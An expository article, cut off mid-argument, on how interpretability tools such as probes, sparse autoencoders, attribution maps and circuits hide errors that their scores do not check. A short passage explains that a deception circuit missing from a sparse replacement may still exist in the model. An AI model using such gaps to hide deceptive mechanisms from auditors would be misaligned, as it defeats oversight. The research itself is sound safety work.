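# When interpretability tools hide their own errors in dimensions no metric checks

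## What the tools are trained to do and what they leave unmeasured

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Most current work concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. This matters for safety because a model might pass every test its developers run and still follow rules that lead it to behave badly elsewhere.

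For each token, each layer of a language model computes an activation, which is a vector of often thousands of numbers. Later layers use these activations to compute the model's output. People can't read activations directly, so researchers build tools that translate them, or the computation that connects them, into something a person can inspect.

Researchers fit or select each tool to do well on some quantity, its training score. An explanation can do well on that score and still differ from the model in a way that has little or no effect on the score. This difference is an unmeasured error. To find one, an auditor needs an auxiliary check, which tests the explanation on something other than its training score. Researchers usually use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model computes, but they measure it in different ways, so a claim of faithfulness means little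 until the reader knows which measure the study used.

### The tools and their scores

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of an input from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Researchers label a set of activations with the property, fit the classifier on some of them, and report its accuracy on the rest. That accuracy does not measure what the model does with the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes can reliably recover a linguistic property even when the model cannot use it for its task.

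A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, rebuilds each activation from a small number of learned directions, its latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, give the standard training score, which the SAE has to make as small as possible:

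‖h − ĥ‖² + φ‖z‖₁

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, z lists how strongly each latent is active, and φ sets the penalty on using many latents at once. The squared error weights error equally in every direction, whether or not the later layers respond to it.

A transcoder is also a sparse network, but it imitates a component of the model. It receives the component's input, and training minimises the squared error between its output and the component's output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that transcoders generally had larger errors than SAEs, and attributes this to the SAE's easier task of reconstructing its own input. The squared error does not measure how the transcoder gets from input to output. Two networks can produce the same outputs through different internal steps, so a transcoder may contain steps that the model never performs.

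An attribution map gives each part of the input a number meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. One common method multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Attribution maps usually need no training, but researchers still choose between them by a score, such as the correlation between the map's numbers and the change in output when each part is removed in turn. This kind of score misses joint effects. Suppose a passage states the answer to a question in two sentences. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so a map that assigns zero to both matches the test perfectly, even though removing both would leave the passage without the answer.

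A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. A much-studied example is indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. To score a circuit, researchers leave it running and replace the signals on all other connections. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual replacements: activations from another prompt, averages over many prompts, and zeros. Researchers then measure how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's, averaged over prompts. This average can hide what happens on a small group of prompts, including those the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compared four circuits for indirect object identification, using averages as replacements. The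 circuits preserved 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but reproduced only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors, so they explain little about why the model goes wrong.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that uses two language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One model turns an activation h into a text z, and the other rebuilds the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖², where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both models on summaries of the source text, and by adding a penalty during the main training. The reconstruction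 score also does not check whether the text is true, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that reconstruction often fails to separate a true text from a fluent one containing a false claim.

### The checks

Variance explained is the most common measure of a reconstruction:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Variance explained is 0 for a reconstruction that always returns the mean activation, h̄, and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8. For an SAE or an NLA, variance explained is the reconstruction part of the training score in different units, so it cannot provide a separate check on either.

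KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities move when an explanation replaces the original computation. If p is the original distribution over possible answers and q is the distribution after the replacement, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where the sum runs over the answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. Computed values are less tidy. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, tested the standard formulas in a widely used software library. In single precision, more than 85% of the results were off by at least 1% when the true divergence was near 10⁻⁷, and at smaller values about 30% came out negative. A very small reported divergence may therefore be rounding error. The order of p and q also matters. Geng and colleagues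 put the original model first, while Braun and colleagues put the altered model first, and the two orders generally give different numbers.

Activation patching tests whether part of a model's internal state affects the output. The researcher runs the model on one input, copies in all or part of an activation from a run on another input, and lets the computation continue. The effect is M(original run) − M(patched run), where M is some number read off the output, such as the log odds of the correct answer. Inserting zeros or an average instead of a copied activation is usually called ablation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the result can vary with the choice of M and with how the researcher alters the input.

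Distributed alignment search (DAS) tries to find which part of an activation matters, which patching the whole activation cannot show. The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model stores the recipient's name at a certain layer. If so, swapping the stored name between two prompts should swap the answers. DAS then learns a direction, or a subspace made of several directions, and patches only the part of the activation that lies along it. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. Because DAS fits the direction to make swaps succeed, a high share on the prompts used for fitting is again a training score.

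Held-out behaviour is what the model does on inputs or tasks that played no part in fitting or selecting the explanation. Geng and colleagues scored circuits on 100 prompts per task, then used 100 different prompts to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. On most tasks they counted agreement with the model's mistakes as success, because a circuit is meant to explain the model, not to solve the task. Barez and colleagues propose testing whether people who are shown an explanation predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who are not. Held-out inputs can still resemble the ones used for fitting, and agreement on them is then weak evidence about other kinds of input.

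### A worked example

In a simple example, an activation has only two parts, a and b, which vary independently. Part a has mean 0 and variance 99. Part b is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1 and the total variance is 100. The model outputs yes or no, and the log odds of yes are 2b, so a has no effect on the output. The model outputs yes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, when b is +1, and no with the same probability when b is −1.

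Now compare two reconstructions. Each keeps one part and sets the other to its mean, which is 0.

| What the later layers receive | Variance explained | Probability of the model's original answer | KL divergence from the original, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100% | 0.88 | 0 |
| a only | 99% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| b only | 1% | 0.88 | 0 |

The reconstruction that keeps a has an average squared error of 1 out of 100, so it explains 99% of the variance. But without b the log odds are always 0, and the model gives both answers equal probability. The divergence is 0.88 × log(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 × log(0.12/0.50), or about 0.33 nats. (With the altered model first, it would be about 0.43.) A higher score would not necessarily help. If a had a variance of 9,999, the same reconstruction would explain 99.99% of the variance, and the model would still give both answers equal probability.

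The reconstruction that keeps b fails on variance explained but has a KL divergence of zero. If the only question is how the model answers these inputs, it is the better explanation by far. But the KL divergence is zero only for these inputs. If the later layers answer from a on some other type of prompt, the reconstruction would destroy the answer there, and testing on the original inputs would not reveal it.

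Networks that learn from data can show a similar imbalance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly by either feature. Both features played the same role in the layer just before the output, but the simple one carried over 50% of the variance and the complex one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first reported these experiments, points out that a squared-error score for SAEs favours features with high variance and may neglect others that matter to the computation. Large models show signs of this too. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report an SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed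 33% of the variance outside the single largest direction.

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on KL divergence instead. These SAEs needed fewer active latents than ordinary ones to preserve the model's performance, but they reproduced the activations of later layers much worse, which suggests that the model was reaching similar outputs through different computations. Adding the reconstruction error at later layers to the training loss largely removed this problem, but it gave the SAEs another quantity to fit.

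### Three claims an explanation may support

The example also helps separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that an activation contains some information, that the model uses it, and that the explanation omits nothing important.

A probe can support the claim that information is present. In the example, a probe could read the sign of a with perfect accuracy, although a has no influence on the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different classifier might have found it. Success can also mislead about which property is present. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to doctors in such data may equally be responding to men,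 and only data that includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors can distinguish the two readings.

To show that the model uses the information, someone has to change it and observe the result. Replacing a in the example changes nothing, while reversing b moves the log odds from 2 to −2. Results in real models are less clear. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disabled some components of a language model and later components partly compensated, to a degree that varied with the input. A small effect therefore does not prove that a component was unused. Even a large effect shows only that the output depends on the component, not which operation the component performs, so Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role.

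The claim that nothing important is missing is the hardest to support, and it is the one a safety audit most often needs. It covers every input that matters, including those nobody tried, whereas each check covers only a sample. In the example, neither 99% of variance explained nor a KL divergence of zero established it. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who look for a deception circuit in a sparse replacement of a model, find none, and want to declare the model safe. The model itself could still contain the mechanism, because the replacement may produce the same outputs in a different way. According to Barez and colleagues, the researchers could report only that they had not found the mechanism in the replacement.

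## What proofs show about explanations that score equally well

Suppose two explanations of a model both score s, but one implies that the model has some property P and the other implies that it does not. Then a score of s cannot establish whether the model has P.

*Proof.* If a score of s were enough to establish what an explanation implies, the model would both have P, as E₁ implies, and lack P, as E₂ implies. This is a contradiction, so a score of s is not enough.

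The argument applies to any score or list of scores on which the two explanations tie. To tell them apart, an auditor needs a check on which their results would differ, such as the female doctor in Lee and colleagues' example.

The proposition is almost trivial. It matters only if such ties occur with the tools researchers use, and proofs or exhaustive counts show that they do for attribution maps, causal alignments and circuits.

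### Attribution maps

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied maps with two common properties. A map is complete if its numbers add up to the model's output on the input minus the model's average output on some baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the model adds up one function per feature, each feature gets the number it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, produce maps with both properties.

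People often use these maps to answer local questions, such as whether a higher credit score would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. The maps can fail at this even for models with one feature. If the feature's value is 0 and the baseline is −1, completeness fixes the attribution at f(0) − f(−1). Model A is f(x) = x. Model B is f(x) = −x for x ≥ −0.2, and below that it falls in a straight line from 0.2 to −1 at x = −1. Both attributions are 1, but a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's. The attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which has no bearing on the user's question.

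The general theorem concerns any test that reads only the map and has to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its sensitivity and specificity are its worst-case chances of a correct verdict, one for each behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it already reaches this limit. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviours being compared with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. The theorem does not hold for purely linear models, where the maps give the right answer.

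A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a zero attribution guarantee that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who studied eligibility rules for cancer trials and took near-zero Shapley values (which SHAP computes) to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' measured survival.

One reply is to ask a narrower question and answer it directly. For small enough changes, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For larger ones, the user can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user asks whether a change of up to 0.05 in the feature can move the output by 0.01. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials detect such an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, and produce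 no false positives. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, detecting an effect with over 90% probability takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the result answers only that question about that one image.

### Alignment maps

Distributed alignment search scores a hypothesised algorithm by how often swapping part of an activation between inputs has the predicted effect. An alignment map determines which part to swap by rewriting the activation in new coordinates and assigning some of them to a variable of the algorithm. After the swap, the researcher reverses the map. In the standard method, the map is linear and in effect a rotation.

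Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They prove that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
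- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result holds because, if an activation still identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that produces it. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation itself, whatever the network does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the theorem as a stronger version of an old triviality argument in philosophy, which holds that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if their states can be matched freely. Many had presumed that causal requirements would block that argument.

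Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. With a non-linear map, the alignment reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, the most complex map scored over 80% on untrained networks.

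These scores came from examples the researchers had not used to fit the map, so an ordinary held-out test did not expose the problem. The problem appeared in a stricter test, where the training and test sets had no names in common and the test score was low.

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring them. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's own progress at the task during training, as one would hope. But the score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map too may have partly learned the task. There is also evidence that some concepts are not stored linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

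Linear maps can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the hypothesised variable, and finds such cases in experiments. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a perfect score, meaning exact agreement under interventions, does not establish where a variable is stored, and that a claim about location needs a further condition, which assigns each variable its own separate part of the network.

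### Circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent ways to label its neurons with logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

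They also searched in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for them in the network. They found 159 ways to place one or the other so that every intervention had the predicted effect. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible, because they differed on which algorithm the network runs or where it runs.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one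 candidate.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether this matters. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which posit different entities and make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so. By the proposition above, this is safe as long as the tied explanations agree on what the auditor wants to know. If the auditor wants to know which component to disable, two circuits that produce the same outputs may still point to different components.

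Researchers disagree about whether rival circuits in language models are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. An auditor therefore has to test whether two circuits are equivalent before treating them as such.

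### What a guarantee requires

A guarantee has to specify the property it covers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report by the company Guide Labs, defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The explanation must predict, within that tolerance, how much each intervention changes the output, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in training. Such a guarantee can miss an incomplete label. In the report's example, a variable labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, and the explanation could still correctly predict the effect of every change to the variable.

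Compact proofs guarantee a model's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head, a component that moves information between positions. The head gave far more weight to larger numbers and copied whatever it attended to. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

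To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues had to account for everything it left out. A normal circuit test replaces the rest of the model with averages or zeros, but a proof must assume that the rest takes the worst possible values. An input counts as correct if the model would still answer correctly. The share of such inputs is a lower bound on the model's accuracy. This bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a poor explanation only weakens it.

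| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its separate paths and check far fewer cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one worst case | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also use cheap approximations of the attention and of the path that bypasses it | 2 million | 28.3% |

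The models are equally accurate in every row, but the guarantee weakens because the shorter proofs assume the worst case about more of the computation. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for models that fitted the simplified description of attention more closely. The bound can therefore help to grade an explanation and to choose between explanations that otherwise score equally. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival accounts of networks trained on an algebraic task by converting them into proofs. Its own account gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than the earlier accounts did.

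The main obstacle is that small errors compound. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. Their models had one layer and none of the other components of a normal language model. Researchers have since applied the method to somewhat harder algorithmic tasks, but *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) still describes writing the proofs by hand as the key bottleneck for larger models. The proofs also establish only accuracy. Running the model on every input gives the best bound in the table without explaining how the model works.

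Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different and much cheaper to prove: that a circuit would stay the same if the researcher had used slightly different examples to find it. Their method deletes examples at random, runs any circuit-finding algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the algorithm selects it in nearly every run. With 99.9% confidence, each decision to keep or exclude a component then survives any r insertions, deletions or replacements of examples, where

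r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, τ is the share of runs that must agree, and the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1, so the guarantee covers a single edit. Anani and colleagues reached r = 59 with larger datasets, but by the formula this requires deleting more than 98% of the examples in each run. Because the method reuses computations between runs, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit. Anani and colleagues applied it to image classifiers and GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

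Stability does not imply faithfulness. An algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same arbitrary circuit would be certified as fully stable. Certified circuits can also behave very differently from the model. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model classified 7% correctly and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement, since the circuits seem to have dropped components that respond to misleading cues. But the circuits and the model must have disagreed on at least 87% of those photographs, so the circuits fail as an account of what the model does with them.

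### How often the errors occur

The theorems show that an error can occur but give little information about how often it does. Bilodeau and colleagues' main result is about the worst case among all models in a class, and training may rarely produce models like B above. Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map exists, but that doesn't mean anyone could learn it from limited data. Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit a network but didn't measure how often researchers choose a misleading one.

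Bilodeau and colleagues give partial evidence of how often attributions are wrong. For one simple family of curves, they prove that a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the models, though this figure depends on how they sampled the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one feature at a time to see how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted these changes little better than guessing in almost all tests. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The networks were all small classifiers, so language models would have to be tested separately.

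## Reconstruction error and output change measured in real models

In the earlier example, a reconstruction kept part a of the activation, which carried 99% of the variance, and lost part b, which determined the answer. Variance is often similarly concentrated in the activations of trained language models. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that a single direction carried 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

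### When one direction carries most of the variance

The cause is massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates of the vector at a few token positions, often including the first. Early layers produce them, and their values can be much the same whatever the text is about. They lead later layers to attend to the tokens that carry them, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

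The first principal component (PC1) of a set of activations is the direction along which they vary most. A few tokens with massive activations have very long vectors that all point roughly the same way, so PC1 points that way too.

This has a direct effect on variance explained. Let w be the share of the total variance that lies along PC1. Any error splits into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way. This gives

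U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

where U is the fraction of the total variance that the SAE leaves unexplained, U₁ is the fraction it leaves unexplained along PC1, and U₂ is the fraction it leaves unexplained everywhere else. Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 the content variance. Errors along PC1 are the most costly in training, so SAEs learn to reconstruct it almost perfectly and U₁ is close to zero. Then U is about (1 − w) × U₂, and the error on the content is about 1/(1 − w) times larger than the reported error.

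In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 carries 99.888% of the variance, and the SAEs failed to explain 33.0% of the remaining 0.112%. The reported error is 0.00112 × 0.330, or about 0.00037, which is about 890 times smaller than the error on the remainder. This gives the figure quoted earlier, 99.96% of variance explained. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and ignored everything else would still score 99.89%.

| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | Variance explained | Content variance left unexplained |
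|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B rank best in the table by the usual score but worst on content, while those for Gemma-2-9B rank worst by the usual score but second on content.

The model depends on PC1, which is an argument for the weight that variance explained gives it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the overall average, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats per token, while doing the same to a random direction changed the loss by less than 0.01. (The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.) But PC1 seems to hold little information about the text. In GPT-2, giving each token the average PC1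 value for its position in the text left the loss almost unchanged. Probes for sentiment, topic and emotion in Qwen averaged 86.2% accuracy on full activations, 86.3% on activations without PC1, and 38.7% on PC1 alone. Variance explained therefore hardly measures the part of the activations that matters most for studying what the model represents about a text.

The simplest remedy is to report the content error separately. Another is to rescale the activations before training, but this can worsen the usual score, variance explained. On Qwen, whitening, which gives all directions roughly equal variance, reduced the content error by 39% but multiplied the total error by 2.4. A researcher choosing between SAEs by variance explained would have rejected the one with the lower content error.

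How much this matters for published dictionaries depends on how their developers prepared the data. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2, the content error was typically 2% to 5% larger than the total error. In Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice as large, and in Qwen Scope about 99 times as large. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations before training, and when Delisle and Tan also removed about 0.8% of the activations from the test, the gap almost disappeared in the early and middle layers. Excluding them makes the comparison fair, but the score then no longer covers those tokens. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on GPT-2 with this kind of filter. These SAEs did well on ordinary tokens, but across all tokens their squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, which is worse than always returning the mean.

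### Latents that change from one training run to the next

PC1 also distorts the ranking of latents. Researchers often judge how much each latent matters by setting it alone to zero and measuring how much the model's loss rises. One would expect the top-ranked latents to be the most dependable and to reappear if the SAE were trained again.

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. They counted a latent as shared if another run had learned a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

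This happens because these are TopK SAEs, which keep the 64 most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero. There is no penalty on how active those 64 are. Such an SAE can rebuild the PC1 signal with one latent that points along PC1, or with several that point only partly along it, as long as their perpendicular parts cancel.

Suppose v is a direction of length 1 along PC1, u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to it, and the SAE has two latents:

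d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

To rebuild a signal of size a along v, the SAE activates each latent at a/(2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel, leaving exactly a · v. This works for every angle θ between 0° and 90° and every choice of u, so infinitely many dictionaries have zero error. The training score does not favor any of them, and each run ends up with a different one.

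The example also shows why such latents look important. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of a², because the whole signal is gone. Removing only one leaves a²/(4 cos² θ), because nothing cancels the sideways part of the other. At θ = 80° this is about 8.3a², so removing one latent does over eight times as much damage as removing both. The damage comes from the way the SAE paired its latents, and need not reflect anything the model represents along u. To check this in real models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the 50 top latents, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

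If this explanation is right, penalizing the size of the activations should make latents more reproducible across runs. The two latents above have a total activation of a/cos θ, which is smallest when both point straight along PC1. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active latents and the content error both changed by less than 1%, so no one could have identified the reproducible dictionaries from the usual scores.

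However, the penalty did not replace the partly aligned latents with a single aligned one, contrary to what the simple example suggests. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. They became repeatable across runs because the penalty favoured the same solution each time. Agreement between runs can come from the training objective, so it doesn't prove that the model uses those latents.

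A second remedy, which Delisle and Tan call the bypass, is to subtract the PC1 part of each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact PC1 part back to the reconstruction. The table gives the share of latents that recurred in another run.

| Model | All latents | 50 most important | 50 most important, with the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
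| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 94.5% |

On Qwen, the bypass also reduced the unexplained content from 33.0% to 21.8%. Inserting the SAE into the model raised the loss by 0.115 nats per token without the bypass and by 0.065 with it. These improvements came partly because, on tokens with massive activations, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions aligned with PC1. In the other models, the content error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. For an existing SAE, it is enough to leave latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking. The 50 most important remaining latents recurred at rates of 77.5% to 96%.

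The Gemma-2 models and the last layer of Pythia-1.4B did not have the problem. PC1 carries 78% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, 70% in Gemma-2-9B, and only 11% in that Pythia layer. The Gemma-2 models' top latents were already highly reproducible. In Llama-3.1-8B, the massive activations sit mainly at the first token, and leaving that token out reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3%. Leaving it out hardly helps with Qwen, where PC1 still carries 99.7%. An auditor would have to measure PC1's share for the particular model and layer.

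Other checks gave mixed results on whether the bypass had improved anything. In a causal test, Delisle and Tan tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. With latents from the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded the latents aligned with PC1, it worked in 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 65% of cases with either ranking. Sparse probing is a common benchmark in which a classifier has to predict a property from a few latents. But a researcher who relied on it would have missed the problem, because ordinary and bypass SAEs differed by less than one percentage point on average.

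### Reproducibility beyond the top of the ranking

PC1 explains why the top of the ranking was unstable, but not why so many other latents fail to recur. In most of the models, the bypass barely changed the share of all latents that recurred. Paulo and Belrose (2025), whose results Delisle and Tan summarise, had already found that only 30% of latents recurred between runs on Llama-3-8B.

More training data improves SAEs in ways the usual scores barely capture. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, those trained on less data preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million tokens, and 25 million tokens came very close. The researchers then paired the latents one to one,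 comparing both the direction that detects each latent and the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Only 2% of latents had a close match in the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after training on 50 million. A researcher who stopped adding data when the reconstruction stopped improving would therefore have stopped long before most latents matched those learned from 500 million tokens.

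Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. One condition is that the training objective has only one best set of latents, ignoring their order. The pair of latents above shows how this condition can fail. If many dictionaries reconstruct a signal equally well, more data can't determine which is right.

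Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), whom both papers cite, found that individual latents often fail to recur, but the subspaces they span largely do, and that the stable latents carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. Delisle and Tan found the reverse only at the very top of the ranking, where the most important latents were the least stable. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19. A recurring subspace supports a claim that the model represents something there, but it doesn't support a label on one particular latent, which would need at least a second training run.

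### How much the reconstruction changes the output

KL divergence seems to avoid the problem with PC1, since it weights an error by its effect on the model's predictions, but that effect still has to be compared with a baseline. In an early experiment, Gurnee (2024) compared SAE errors with random errors of the same size. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) later repeated the experiment with better baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

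Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from the original as the reconstruction. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the output 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token, so errors building up over the text did not cause it. The tendency of SAEs to produce vectors that are too short did not cause it either. For SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

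The result suggested that SAEs go wrong in just those directions that matter to the model. There were two main objections.

The first was that random directions are a weak baseline. Activations in GPT-2 Small have 768 coordinates, so a random direction has on average only 1/768 (0.13%) of its squared length along any given direction. If the later layers respond mainly to a limited number of directions, a random error will lie mostly outside them, and almost any realistic error will change the output more.

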